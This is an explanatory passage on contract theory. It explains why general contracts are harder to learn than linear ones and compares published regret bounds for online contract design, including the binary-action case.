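General contracts are harder to learn than linear ones because they can depend on very rare outcomes. Suppose hard work produces a certain result once in a million attempts, and no other action ever produces it. A principal who knew this could get the first-best by paying only for that result, but a sample of a few thousand attempts would probably not include it. *The Complexity of Contracts* shows that learning by sampling each action's outcomes works only under strong assumptions, such as a lower limit on how rare an outcome can be.

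The principal may also have to learn which contract is best while paying the agent. In each of T rounds, she offers a contract and sees only the outcome. Her regret is the total profit she loses compared with offering the best contract every time. For linear contracts, the best algorithms' regret grows like T^(2/3). *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) finds that the best algorithms' regret grows like T^(m/(m+1)) when contracts can set a separate payment between 0 and 1 for each of m outcomes, closing a gap between earlier upper and lower bounds.

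Ignoring constants, these exponents mean that reducing the average loss per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds with linear contracts. With general contracts, it takes 10,000 times as many for three outcomes and 100 billion times as many for ten.

Linear contracts are easier to learn because if the principal offers a share slightly above the best one, the agent works at least as hard and she loses only the extra share. With general contracts, a small error in any payment may lead the agent to choose a different action. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) uses this sensitivity to construct its worst case. It divides the possible contracts into small cubes, one for each action, and makes one cube more profitable than the others. The principal has to search through the cubes, and their number grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

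That construction needs a huge number of actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) shows that the number of outcomes doesn't matter if the agent has only two actions. Regret grows like T^(2/3) even if an adversary chooses the sequence of agents. If the principal faces the same agent every time, it grows roughly like √T, because she can narrow down the point at which he switches actions by repeatedly testing contracts on either side of it.
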